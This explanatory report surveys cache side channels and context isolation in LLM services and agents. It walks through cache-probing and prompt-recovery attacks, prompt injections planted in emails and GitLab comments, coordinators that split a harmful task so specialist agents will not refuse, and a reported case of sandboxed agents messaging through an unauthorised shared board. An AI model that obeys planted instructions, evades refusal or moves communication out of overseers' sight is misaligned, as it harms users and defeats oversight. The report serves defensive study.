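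The model still writes each answer afresh. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, states that the response is identical to the one the customer would get without the cache, though in practice there can be tiny numerical differences. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that each number in the vectors from an OpenAI embedder changed by about 0.00001 to 0.0001 when the reply came from the cache, perhaps because the server stored its work at lower precision. Such a difference could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, but it carries none of the other customer's text. A correct prefix cache therefore discloses information about the other customer without contaminating Bob's answer. It departs from noninterference only because the other customer's activity can change how long Bob waits.

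### What a fast reply reveals

Suppose Alice gives the assistant a confidential draft contract of 10,000 tokens. A competitor has obtained a copy and wants to know whether anyone is working with it. In this invented example, the server processes 10,000 tokens a second and everything else takes 0.2 seconds, so the first word of a response to a new text of that length arrives after 1.2 seconds. When the competitor sends the contract, the first word arrives after 0.2 seconds, so somebody else has probably sent the same opening recently.

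He has learned nothing about who sent it, and his own request has put the contract into the cache, so asking again would prove nothing. He also needed the exact text from the first token, including any instructions the assistant puts in front of the contract. The answer can still be useful. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), it can confirm that a confidential set of instructions is in use, that a supposedly leaked one is genuine, or that somebody is processing a particular document.

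### Measurements on commercial services

Real response times vary with the network and the server's load, so Gu and colleagues used a statistical test. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent, and timed the first word of each reply. For one set of 250 requests, another account had already sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. For the other set of 250, every prompt was new. Without a shared cache, both sets of times would come from the same distribution. The test statistic is the largest lead of the first set over the second,

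$$D = \max_t \big( F_{\text{sent before}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \big),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of replies that arrived within time $t$. They reported caching only if a lead this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, with a stricter limit where they tested several times.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024, which found caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache across all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI the model was an embedding model, and at the other five it was a small Llama chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

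The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek reported cache use in each response, but its response times showed no difference. Some of the other providers without a positive result may therefore also have had caches. Single replies were less conclusive than sets of 250. Most services scored around 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition, and scores fell towards 0.5 as prompts got shorter.

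Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing across organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedder before the paper came out, so the list of seven reflects how the providers worked in 2024.

### Present boundaries, and relays that remove them

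According to its current documentation, OpenAI does not share caches across organisations. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of its service that Google manages, it separates them only by organisation.

Providers draw these boundaries by account. If Alice and Bob's assistant uses one account for the whole firm, the provider may treat their prompts as one customer's. This matters little if Bob sees only a chat window, because the assistant's software adds its own text and delays, but it matters more if he can send prompts directly to the model. OpenAI lets an application attach a separate key to each user's requests, and recommends doing so to guard against "cache-hit probing", its term for testing candidate prompts to see which are cached.

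A person who can send prompts directly may not need to time anything, since both companies report how many input tokens came from the cache. Sun and colleagues used this number to test relays, which pass many customers' requests to model providers. A relay often gives each customer a separate password but uses one provider account for all of them, like the single service account for the firm's ledger. None of the five open-source relay programs they ran gave customers separate provider accounts by default, and all five let one customer detect another's prompts when the two shared an account, with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

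The researchers tested pairs of their own accounts on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found that one account could detect the other's prompts for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7 per cent of the volume. Creating more provider accounts is a limited remedy. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own workspace. It would have to pass on something that identifies the customer, as OpenAI's key does, and make sure that no later step drops it.

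### Recovering text from a shared cache

The competitor in the example already had the contract. A more serious attack would recover text the attacker has never seen by guessing what comes next and checking whether the cache contains each guess. Gu and colleagues tried this but could not make it practical, because they could not reliably detect one additional token, a single wrong guess ruins all later ones, and the cache also stores every guess.

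Wu and colleagues recovered simulated users' prompts in a laboratory, on one graphics processor running Llama2-13B. They report average success rates of 99 per cent for recovering what a user had typed into a known template, 98 per cent for recovering the template, and 95 per cent with no prior knowledge. The 99 per cent includes partial recovery. The server gave priority to requests that matched more of the cache, so the order of the replies revealed a match more clearly than their timing would have. The attacker also generated guesses with the same model that the server was running.

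*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered prompts from response times instead. Gu and colleagues considered an early version of that attack unlikely to work in practice, because it had no network delay, relied on knowledge of typical prompts and could clear the cache between measurements. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) covers newer caches that reuse a passage even when the text before it differs. In *Where the Savings Go* (2026), Sun and Xiao, who also worked on *KeyPooling*, tested only whether a known text is in the cache.

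| Attack | What it finds out | Requests needed | Main conditions besides a shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A user's gender, age, weight and height | 60 in total | Known template; priority for cached text |
| *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* | A prompt, token by token | About 113 per token | A predictor trained to guess the next token |
| *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* | Which of five candidates a secret is | About 21 in total | Known template; a cache that reuses passages anywhere |
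| Sun and Xiao | Whether a known text is in the cache | 20 to 176 per text on a busy server | Few other requests at the same moment |

Large blocks make it harder to recover unknown text. With 16-token blocks, a guess matches only if all 16 tokens are right. If each token had only four plausible values, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations. But large blocks give little protection to a form when the attacker knows everything in it except one diagnosis, since the attacker can try the likely ones.

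Testing for a known text worked well on a single server. Sun and Xiao measure an attack's advantage, which is the share of tests that return "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the share that do when it is not. With traffic recorded from a production service, at up to half the server's capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For texts of 1,024 tokens, it was between 0.60 and 0.71 when four servers shared the work, and at most 0.45 on a different graphics card.

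Even an accurate test gives many false alarms if most candidates are not in the cache. Sun and Xiao calculate from the measured error rates that a positive result is right at least 62 per cent of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but at least 14 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 is. An attacker with a short list does much better. In one test, the victim's software fetched Wikipedia passages to answer a question, and the attacker had to identify which of four passages it had put first. The attacker was right in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, but also knew when the victim was asking.

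In this group, only Sun and colleagues recovered text on a commercial service. On one live relay route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted, with four possibilities per position on average. Recovery is therefore possible outside a laboratory, but this result is far from reading a stranger's prompt. The large providers' boundaries between organisations also remove the shared cache that all these attacks depend on, at least for customers who connect directly.

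### Caches that reuse whole answers

Some applications save even more work by storing complete answers. A semantic cache turns each question into a vector and returns a stored answer if a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes the technique as widely adopted and cites Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Suppose Alice asks how much of her travel allowance is left, and the assistant answers 800 francs. Bob then asks the same question in the same words, and their shared cache returns Alice's answer. The figure is probably wrong for Bob, so it contaminates his work, and it also discloses information about Alice. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because the questions differ only in who asks them.

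A match in this cache skips the last step in the sequence of write, read and act. The model never runs, so it can't detect that the answer belongs to someone else, as it sometimes did with other people's stored logins. The prefix cache avoids this problem because the model still reads Bob's full prompt and writes a new answer.

An attacker can also cause false matches deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* presents a method for adding text to a question so that its vector matches that of a different question. The application can then give a victim the answer to the attacker's question. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* reports that the same kind of cache also leaks information through timing, because a stored answer arrives sooner than a new one.

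The simplest protection is to include the user's identity in the lookup, so that Bob's question can match only his own earlier questions. The firm could still share answers that are the same for everyone, such as office opening hours, but somebody has to decide which answers those are. Separating users would not stop the cache from wrongly matching two questions from the same person. If Bob asks for the May figures and then the June figures, the cache might return the May figures both times.

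### Why agents gain so much from caching

An agent calls the model again after every tool result, and each call includes the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far. Without a cache, the provider has to process the full history on every turn, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains.

Let $P$ be the length of the opening instructions and tool list, $d$ the new text that each request adds, and $n$ the number of requests in a session. The server processes

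$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \quad \text{tokens without a cache, and} \quad P + nd \quad \text{with one.}$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 20 requests that start with the same 8,000 tokens. Each request adds 1,000 new tokens and resends all the earlier ones. The server processes 370,000 tokens without a cache and 28,000 with one, reusing the other 342,000, or 92 per cent. This is close to OpenAI's example of an agent with a reuse rate above 90 per cent.

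OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge 1.25 times the normal rate to store a token in the cache for a short time and 0.1 times the normal rate to reuse it. Reuse costs even less with some of their newest models. The session in the example would cost the same as 69,200 ordinary input tokens, less than a fifth of the price without a cache.

The long openings also help an attacker. Providers usually store an opening only if it meets a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's recent models, and the attacker has to match at least that much. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published openings from the programming agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that anyone could reproduce, enough to meet that minimum.

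### The cost of separate caches

A server can give each customer a separate cache without setting aside separate memory. It includes a value $s$, called a salt, when it computes the first label, so that $h_0 = H(s, b_0)$. Each label depends on the one before it, so the salt changes every later label too. Customers with different salts never match each other's cache entries, even if they send the same text. The salt has to be secret, or at least under the server's control, because a customer who could choose someone else's salt could match entries in that person's cache.

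Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce efficiency. Gu and colleagues expected them to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) states that separation removes most of the efficiency gains. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), a system that shares only part of the cache handled up to 2.66 times as much work as systems with stricter separation, though this is the best result in a paper that advocates partial sharing.

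Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in workload. In the agent example, the session costs 69,200 token equivalents with separate caches, and would cost 60,000 with a shared cache that already contained the 8,000-token opening. Separation adds only about 15 per cent because most of the reused text is the session's own history. If each user asked only one question, separation would raise the cost more than fivefold, from 2,050 to 11,250 token equivalents. An agent with long sessions therefore keeps most of the savings from caching under separation, while a service that answers single questions with long standard instructions loses most of them.

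Separation also takes more memory, because the server stores the same opening once per customer. Wu and colleagues cite roughly one megabyte per token. At that rate, one copy of the 8,000-token opening takes about 8 gigabytes and 50 copies take about 400 gigabytes, while the graphics processor in their experiment has 80. Many newer models need much less memory per token.

A server can avoid most of this by sharing the public opening and adding the salt where the private text begins. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests this way, the private text stayed separate and the estimated cost was only 1.7 to 2.5 per cent higher than with full sharing. The saving depends on putting the public text first, because if the instructions begin with Alice's name, the server can't reuse anything after it for Bob's prompt.

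*CachePrune* and similar systems also rely on software to judge which text is sensitive and which is public, so a wrong judgement leaves private text open to testing. Even when a passage is public, the fact that someone is reading it can be private, as the test with Wikipedia passages shows. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) instead watches for suspicious reuse and isolates the affected openings. But Sun and Xiao found that the first match was still visible, and that the marks *CacheSolidarity* leaves on cached text also revealed matches, each with an advantage of about 0.98.

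For this reason Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, supplied by whichever software can identify the groups. In the firm, that is the assistant's own software, because the provider can't see whether Alice or Bob is asking.

### Masking the timing

A provider could keep one cache for everyone and delay fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. Gu and colleagues mention this option, which would still reduce the provider's computation. *Mirage* (2026) applies the delay only to some requests, so that customers wait no longer than they would with separate caches.

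Delaying the reply does not hide the time the server saved. Servers normally work through a queue without pausing, so when one request needs less work, every request behind it starts sooner. Sun and Xiao found that reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can detect this by timing his own requests in that queue. Even when the fast reply was perfectly disguised, the attacker's advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 on two common server programs. They did not test *Mirage*, but its design does not change the queue, so it probably has the same weakness.

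Random delays can hide the difference, but they have to be long. To bring the advantage down to 0.1, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on every response, including those that didn't involve the cache. Such delays would add far more time than the cache saves customers. They also fail to hide reuse if the bill or usage report still shows the reused tokens.

Sun and Xiao prove a more general limit. Suppose no attacker can tell whether one customer's text is in the cache with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If $k$ other customers have sent a text, and the benefit of a faster reply lies within a range of size $R$, then a customer's average gain from their copies is at most

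$$R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

In an invented example where replies take at most 2 seconds, five others have sent the text and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the cache can save the customer at most 0.1 seconds on average. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the saving is zero, so a customer can't benefit from other people's text without learning something about it. The proof covers customers with ordinary rate limits and assumes that the others don't reveal the text in some other way, such as by changing what they send next.

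A provider can hide the timing of cache matches and still benefit from sharing. *Isonomy* (2026) hides the timing of matches between groups across many servers and claims nearly the throughput of full sharing. Sun and Xiao describe a single-server design that in principle leaks nothing, because the server releases every answer when it would have been ready without sharing. The provider saves energy while the processor is idle, but customers wait at least as long as they would with separate caches.

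## A separate context for each task and each user

Context isolation changes what the model reads, whereas separate caches keep one customer from detecting another's text. A designer who isolates contexts has to decide what to separate, when a context ends and what may pass between contexts.

Suppose the context for task $k$ has three parts: standing instructions $I$ that are the same for every task, declared inputs $d_k$, and the task's own history $h_k$ of messages and tool results:

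$$C_k = (I, d_k, h_k).$$

The context is isolated if another task's history can reach it only through $d_k$. *Turn* (2026) presents a programming language for agents with a similar rule. Each new agent process starts with an empty context, and changes to one process's context don't affect any other's.

Starting a new conversation often doesn't provide a fully separate context, as CarryoverBench showed for saved files. *ContextLeak* (2026) uses the term "cross-task context" for anything that carries over, including memory, the knowledge base and the list of installed tools.

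Many current agents don't have this separation within a conversation either. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, one of them designed mainly for security, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data in one context. They compare this to an operating system that lets programs use one another's memory.

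Isolation has benefits besides security. *HyMem* (2026) keeps an agent's planning and its tool results in separate contexts so that long results don't crowd the plan.

### One request through IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates an assistant's apps from one another. Normally, one model reads the descriptions and results of every app in a single context. In IsolateGPT, each app has its own model instance, context and memory, which together form a "spoke". Each spoke connects only to a central hub.

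Suppose Alice asks the assistant to email the annual report to a customer, and the file is in her cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, a language model, chooses the email app for the job and the cloud drive app to help. It works from Alice's request, her earlier conversations and vetted descriptions of the apps.
2. With Alice's permission, the hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request and the data it needs.
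3. The email spoke's model finds that it needs a file. It can't see which other apps Alice has installed, so it asks the hub for a file-retrieval function.
4. The hub sends back a fixed format for the request and the reply. The email spoke fills in the file name, and ordinary software discards the request if it doesn't fit the format.
5. The hub compares the request with its own plan and asks Alice to approve it. The plan included the cloud drive, so she sees no warning.
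6. The cloud drive spoke fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with Alice's approval. She also has to confirm before the email goes out, because nobody can undo that step.

The plan in step 1 is useful because the hub makes it before any spoke reads a stranger's text. If Alice had asked only for a summary of her latest email, and that email contained an instruction to fetch her tax file, the request for the file would not match the plan and the hub would warn her.

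The separation can also prevent accidental leaks. In one test, a user told a medical app about his heart surgery and then asked a travel app to book a flight. An otherwise similar system with one shared context passed his medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked for permission to share them, and when the user refused, he had to type in the booking details himself.

### IsolateGPT's results

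Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on both systems, using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 per cent got as far as a permission request, and all of these requests carried a warning. The test had no human users, so it doesn't show how many people would have clicked "allow". If users approved one request in ten, 0.76 per cent of the attacks would succeed. People who see several permission requests a day may approve more.

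Isolation did not reduce the share of tasks completed in the tests with apps. Both systems gave the right final answer to every request that needed one app or several independent apps, and to 95 per cent of those in which apps had to work together. The effect on speed depended on the number of apps:

| Request | Number tested | Seconds without isolation | Seconds with isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
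| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |

In the paper's main speed result, the overhead stayed under 30 per cent for about three quarters of the 103 requests. However, 42 of those requests used no app, so there was little to isolate. Where isolation is most useful, requests took roughly twice as long. These figures leave out the time people take to answer permission requests, because the test software approved them all automatically. But every spoke started from scratch, so a service that kept its spokes running would be faster. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, isolation also multiplied the cost by 1.85.

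IsolateGPT separates apps rather than tasks. If Alice receives both payroll questions and job applications by email, the same spoke handles both and keeps a lasting memory of them. Wu and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks within a single app, so an applicant's message could still affect how the email spoke handles the payroll questions.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the main agent

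Kim and colleagues show how much that exclusion matters. They built their own version of IsolateGPT and tested it on two benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 72 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, which contains office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks, and in 84 per cent on AgentBench OS, where an agent works with files through typed commands. Some of these attacks stayed within one app, and others used false information without any hidden command. IsolateGPT was not built to stop either kind, so the test is harsh, but a firm's assistant would face both.

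Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) draws the boundary between trusted and untrusted data instead of between apps. A trusted agent has Alice's full access but doesn't normally read text from untrusted sources. If a web search returns a page, the software stores it and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA1.

Suppose Alice wants the trusted agent to email Bob the date and place of a conference. The trusted agent asks for these two fields, and the software starts a fresh untrusted agent to read the page. This agent has few permissions and sees only the page and the requested format. The software stores the untrusted agent's answers too, and gives the trusted agent two new labels to put in the email. When the email tool runs, the software replaces the labels with the real text, so the trusted agent can send the date and place without reading them.

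Some tasks require an agent to follow outside text, such as an installation guide. PFI then asks the user whether to trust the text and adds it to the trusted agent's context if she agrees. PFI also asks before using untrusted data in an action that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, such as sending an email.

No attack succeeded against PFI on either benchmark with any of the four 2024 models tested. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, even though a real user might have approved the attack. PFI gave about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call.

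The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without a successful attack, averaged over the four models, and how much longer PFI took than an ordinary agent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary agent | PFI | Extra time with PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 27.8% | 55.7% | 63% |
| AgentBench OS | 2.6% | 67.8% | 215% |

PFI also failed some tasks that the ordinary agent completed. Kim and colleagues examined 108 of these failures and found that in about three quarters, the trusted agent had mishandled the untrusted data, most often by using a label incorrectly. Training models to use such labels would probably prevent some of these failures.

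### A lasting agent and a temporary one

PFI limits what the untrusted agent sees, but the trusted agent still has access to everything. AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, gives each task a temporary agent and limits what that agent receives about the user. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, a data minimiser selects the necessary parts of the profile and gives them to the temporary agent. A firewall checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services, and a filter checks its result. The software then discards the temporary agent.

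In the paper's example, a user wants to book a trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service tries to make the temporary agent reveal her social security number. The agent can't reveal the number, even if it fails to recognise the attack, because the data minimiser never provided it.

Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives averages over its four settings. The tool filter is a simpler defence in which, before the agent starts, a model removes the tools the task doesn't need.

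| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

Without a defence, the attack success rate was 44.4 per cent, according to the paper's results for the four settings. The paper's text instead gives 58.84 per cent, which is the average for tasks completed under attack. AgentSandbox still reduced successful attacks by about nine tenths and hardly affected ordinary work.

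It is less clear how much of this reduction comes from the separate context. The tool filter achieved most of the reduction without a separate context, and AgentSandbox also restricts tools. In one of the paper's cases, a fraudulent payment fails because the policy forbids the payment tool. AgentDojo counts several kinds of successful attack, including payments and leaked codes, so the 4.3 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the profile leaked. The benchmark also tests tasks one at a time, so it can't show whether discarding the temporary agent protects the next task.

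The data minimiser is itself a language model instructed to provide only what the task needs. In the PiSAs benchmark, models often misjudged what a task needed when a private detail came attached to a necessary fact. A firm could reduce the risk for routine tasks by listing the permitted fields in advance.

### Notion's Causal Isolation Architecture

Notion, which makes software for shared documents, has a design with a similar purpose. Its chief information security officer, Tsao, describes it in the conference talk *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*. He warns of the danger when one model reads untrusted instructions, sees private data and communicates with outsiders. His Causal Isolation Architecture gives these three functions to separate components, which exchange only "typed abstractions". Another component, the release judge, removes exact private facts from an answer but keeps useful guidance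 based on them. How much it releases depends on who is asking and how sensitive the source is.

Suppose Bob asks what payment terms to offer Keller AG. The assistant could keep the unpaid bills private and just advise him to request payment in advance. But Bob may guess the reason, especially if the assistant rarely gives that advice. Advice based on a private fact usually reveals something about the fact, so the firm has to decide how much disclosure it will accept.

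The evidence for this design is thin. The abstract of Tsao's talk reports no observed leaks and 83 to 100 per cent "measured utility" with OpenAI and Anthropic models, while comparable single agents leaked private facts. It describes the test as "bounded" but doesn't give the number of trials or the attacks used. The number of trials matters because a system that leaks in 10 per cent of attempts would still show no leaks in 30 independent trials about 4 per cent of the time.

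### A comment on an issue, then a summary of it

These designs all need a rule for when a context ends. A GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues shows why. Alice asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that her team is done, and then to summarise the issue. The first request requires permission to write in that issue's comment box, and the second requires only permission to read.

A stranger's comment already in the context might claim that every summary must be posted in a certain public project. If a model works out the new permissions from this context, the comment could lead it to allow the posting.

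Resetting the context prevents this. The model works out the permissions from Alice's second request alone, and the software locks them before a new agent opens the issue. The new agent will read the same false comment, but it can't post anything. The comment could still make the summary inaccurate.

A reset also loses useful information. Suppose Alice mentioned in her first request that the correction will reach customers in June, and this date isn't on the page. The original agent could include it in the summary, but the new one can't. The new agent also has no record that the assistant wrote the latest comment, so it may describe the comment as independent confirmation that the work is finished.

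The reset also takes extra processing. In an invented example, the standing instructions are 8,000 tokens long, the issue is 6,000 and the rest of the conversation is 2,000. At the cache prices given earlier, continuing costs the equivalent of $0.1 \times 16{,}000 = 1{,}600$ ordinary tokens. After a reset, the server can reuse the instructions but has to process and store the issue again, for a total of $0.1 \times 8{,}000 + 1.25 \times 6{,}000 = 8{,}300$. This is about five times as much, but around half the cost of processing the original context without a cache. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces the wait for a new agent by preparing most of its context in advance.

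The software can safely carry over much of the lost information. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes an agent that condenses its context between tasks, and its instructions single out standing instructions and facts the user stated. For issue 745, the software could copy Alice's remark about June word for word and add the number GitLab assigned to the assistant's comment. Neither item depends on what strangers wrote. Carrying over the old agent's account of the discussion would be riskier.

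### How much a restricted value can carry

Like the summary of job applications, the old agent's account would reopen the path that the reset closed. The software can narrow the path by limiting what the account may contain. If a message can take $N$ different values, it carries at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of information. Suppose the old agent may report only whether the issue is open or closed and how many objections remain, from 0 to 15. There are then $2 \times 16 = 32$ possible messages, so each carries at most 5 bits. A summary of 500 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, could carry nearly 2,400 bits. None of the 32 messages can contain an instruction to post in another project.

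An attacker can still influence which message the agent sends, for example by making it report an open issue as closed. An attacker who controlled the sender and could read the reports could also encode a secret of about 100 letters in a hundred reports of 5 bits each. A firm therefore has reason to limit how often the agent sends such messages, as well as what they contain.

The least restricted field in a format limits how much protection the format gives. Wu and colleagues suggest that software could approve dates, whole numbers and web addresses without asking the user. This seems reasonable for dates and numbers, but a correctly formed web address can lead to a fraudulent page or contain private data. For free text, IsolateGPT relies on the user to notice a malicious message, while PFI shows the trusted agent a label instead of the text. PFI has a smaller leak in the other direction,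 because the untrusted agent can learn something about the task from the names of the fields that the trusted agent requests. Kim and colleagues accept this because the trusted agent chooses the names without having read any untrusted text.

Narrow messages can also hide the purpose of a job. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested systems in which a coordinating agent gives each specialist agent a fresh context with only a short instruction. When the overall task was harmful, the coordinators split it into parts and did not pass on the harmful goal, so a specialist that would refuse the whole task may carry out its part. If the firm wants its agents to refuse such tasks, some component has to check the whole request before the coordinator divides it.

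### From one process for everyone to one installation for each customer

The designs so far separate what models read. A company that hosts agents for many customers also has to separate the programs and machines that run the agents. The table shows four common arrangements, from least to most separate.

| Arrangement | What is separate | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| One process for all users | Only what the program's own code keeps apart | The process's memory, files, credentials and tool connections |
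| One session per user within a common process | Each user's conversation | The same process, and often the memory store |
| One virtual machine per session | Processor, working memory and files during the session | The model service, lasting memory, outside tools and the software that assigns sessions |
| One installation per customer | The customer's machines, databases and keys | The vendor's code and often the model provider; within the customer's firm, possibly everything |

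When one process serves all users, a single programming error can mix up their data, as in the TypeScript kit. Giving each user a separate session keeps conversations apart as long as the code always selects the right session, but a tool that can read the process's files may still reach another user's data.

*Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a service that gives every user session its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and files. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the machine and clears its memory. This separation should keep an error in Alice's agent, or a malicious program it runs, from reaching Bob's files.

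AWS's security advice leaves it to the customer to track which user each session belongs to, because the service does not enforce this. If the customer's software gives Bob the identifier of Alice's session, he may reach her data even though the virtual machine works as intended.

A session can also contain several tasks. According to AWS, it ends after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours at most. Alice could therefore check the payroll and read job applications on the same machine in one afternoon, unless the firm's software starts a new session for each task.

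AWS claims that clearing the machine eliminates the risk of contamination between sessions, which is plausible for data that existed only on the machine. But AWS also tells developers to put anything that should last in a separate memory service, and a planted instruction saved there can return in the next session. The agent can also use models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which run outside the virtual machine, so how those services separate their caches still matters. AWS's *Session management* gives a 30-day retention period for data from its separate tool sessions, so some records may remain after the machine is closed.

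Newer services keep more data between sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that an AWS option allows sessions of up to 14 days and shared file systems, and that Microsoft's hosted agent service restores an agent's files when a session resumes. This is convenient for long projects, but harmful files can carry over along with useful ones.

A separate installation for each customer gives the clearest boundary between rival firms. A forgotten permission check like the one in MemClaw could expose one customer's records only to people within that firm. But the vendor has to run and update many copies, and an error in its code still reaches all of them. A separate installation also doesn't keep Alice's data from Bob, since both work for the same customer. Their firm could add a session for each user, a new context for each task and limited credentials.

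### Agents that communicate despite separate sandboxes

Separate machines and contexts isolate agents only if the agents have no other place they can all write to, such as the memory that the kitchen robots shared. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised, according to a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings.

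A designer who checks only whether each agent has its own context would miss a path like this. The designer also needs to list every service the agents can reach and find out whether one agent can write something there that another can read. A tester can put a random marker in one agent's context and search for it in the others, much as Li and colleagues' tool did to find the sources of a context. This can reveal accidental paths, but it may miss one that agents would use only when it helps with a task. A firm that needs strict separation should therefore block all outside connections by default and allow only those the task requires.
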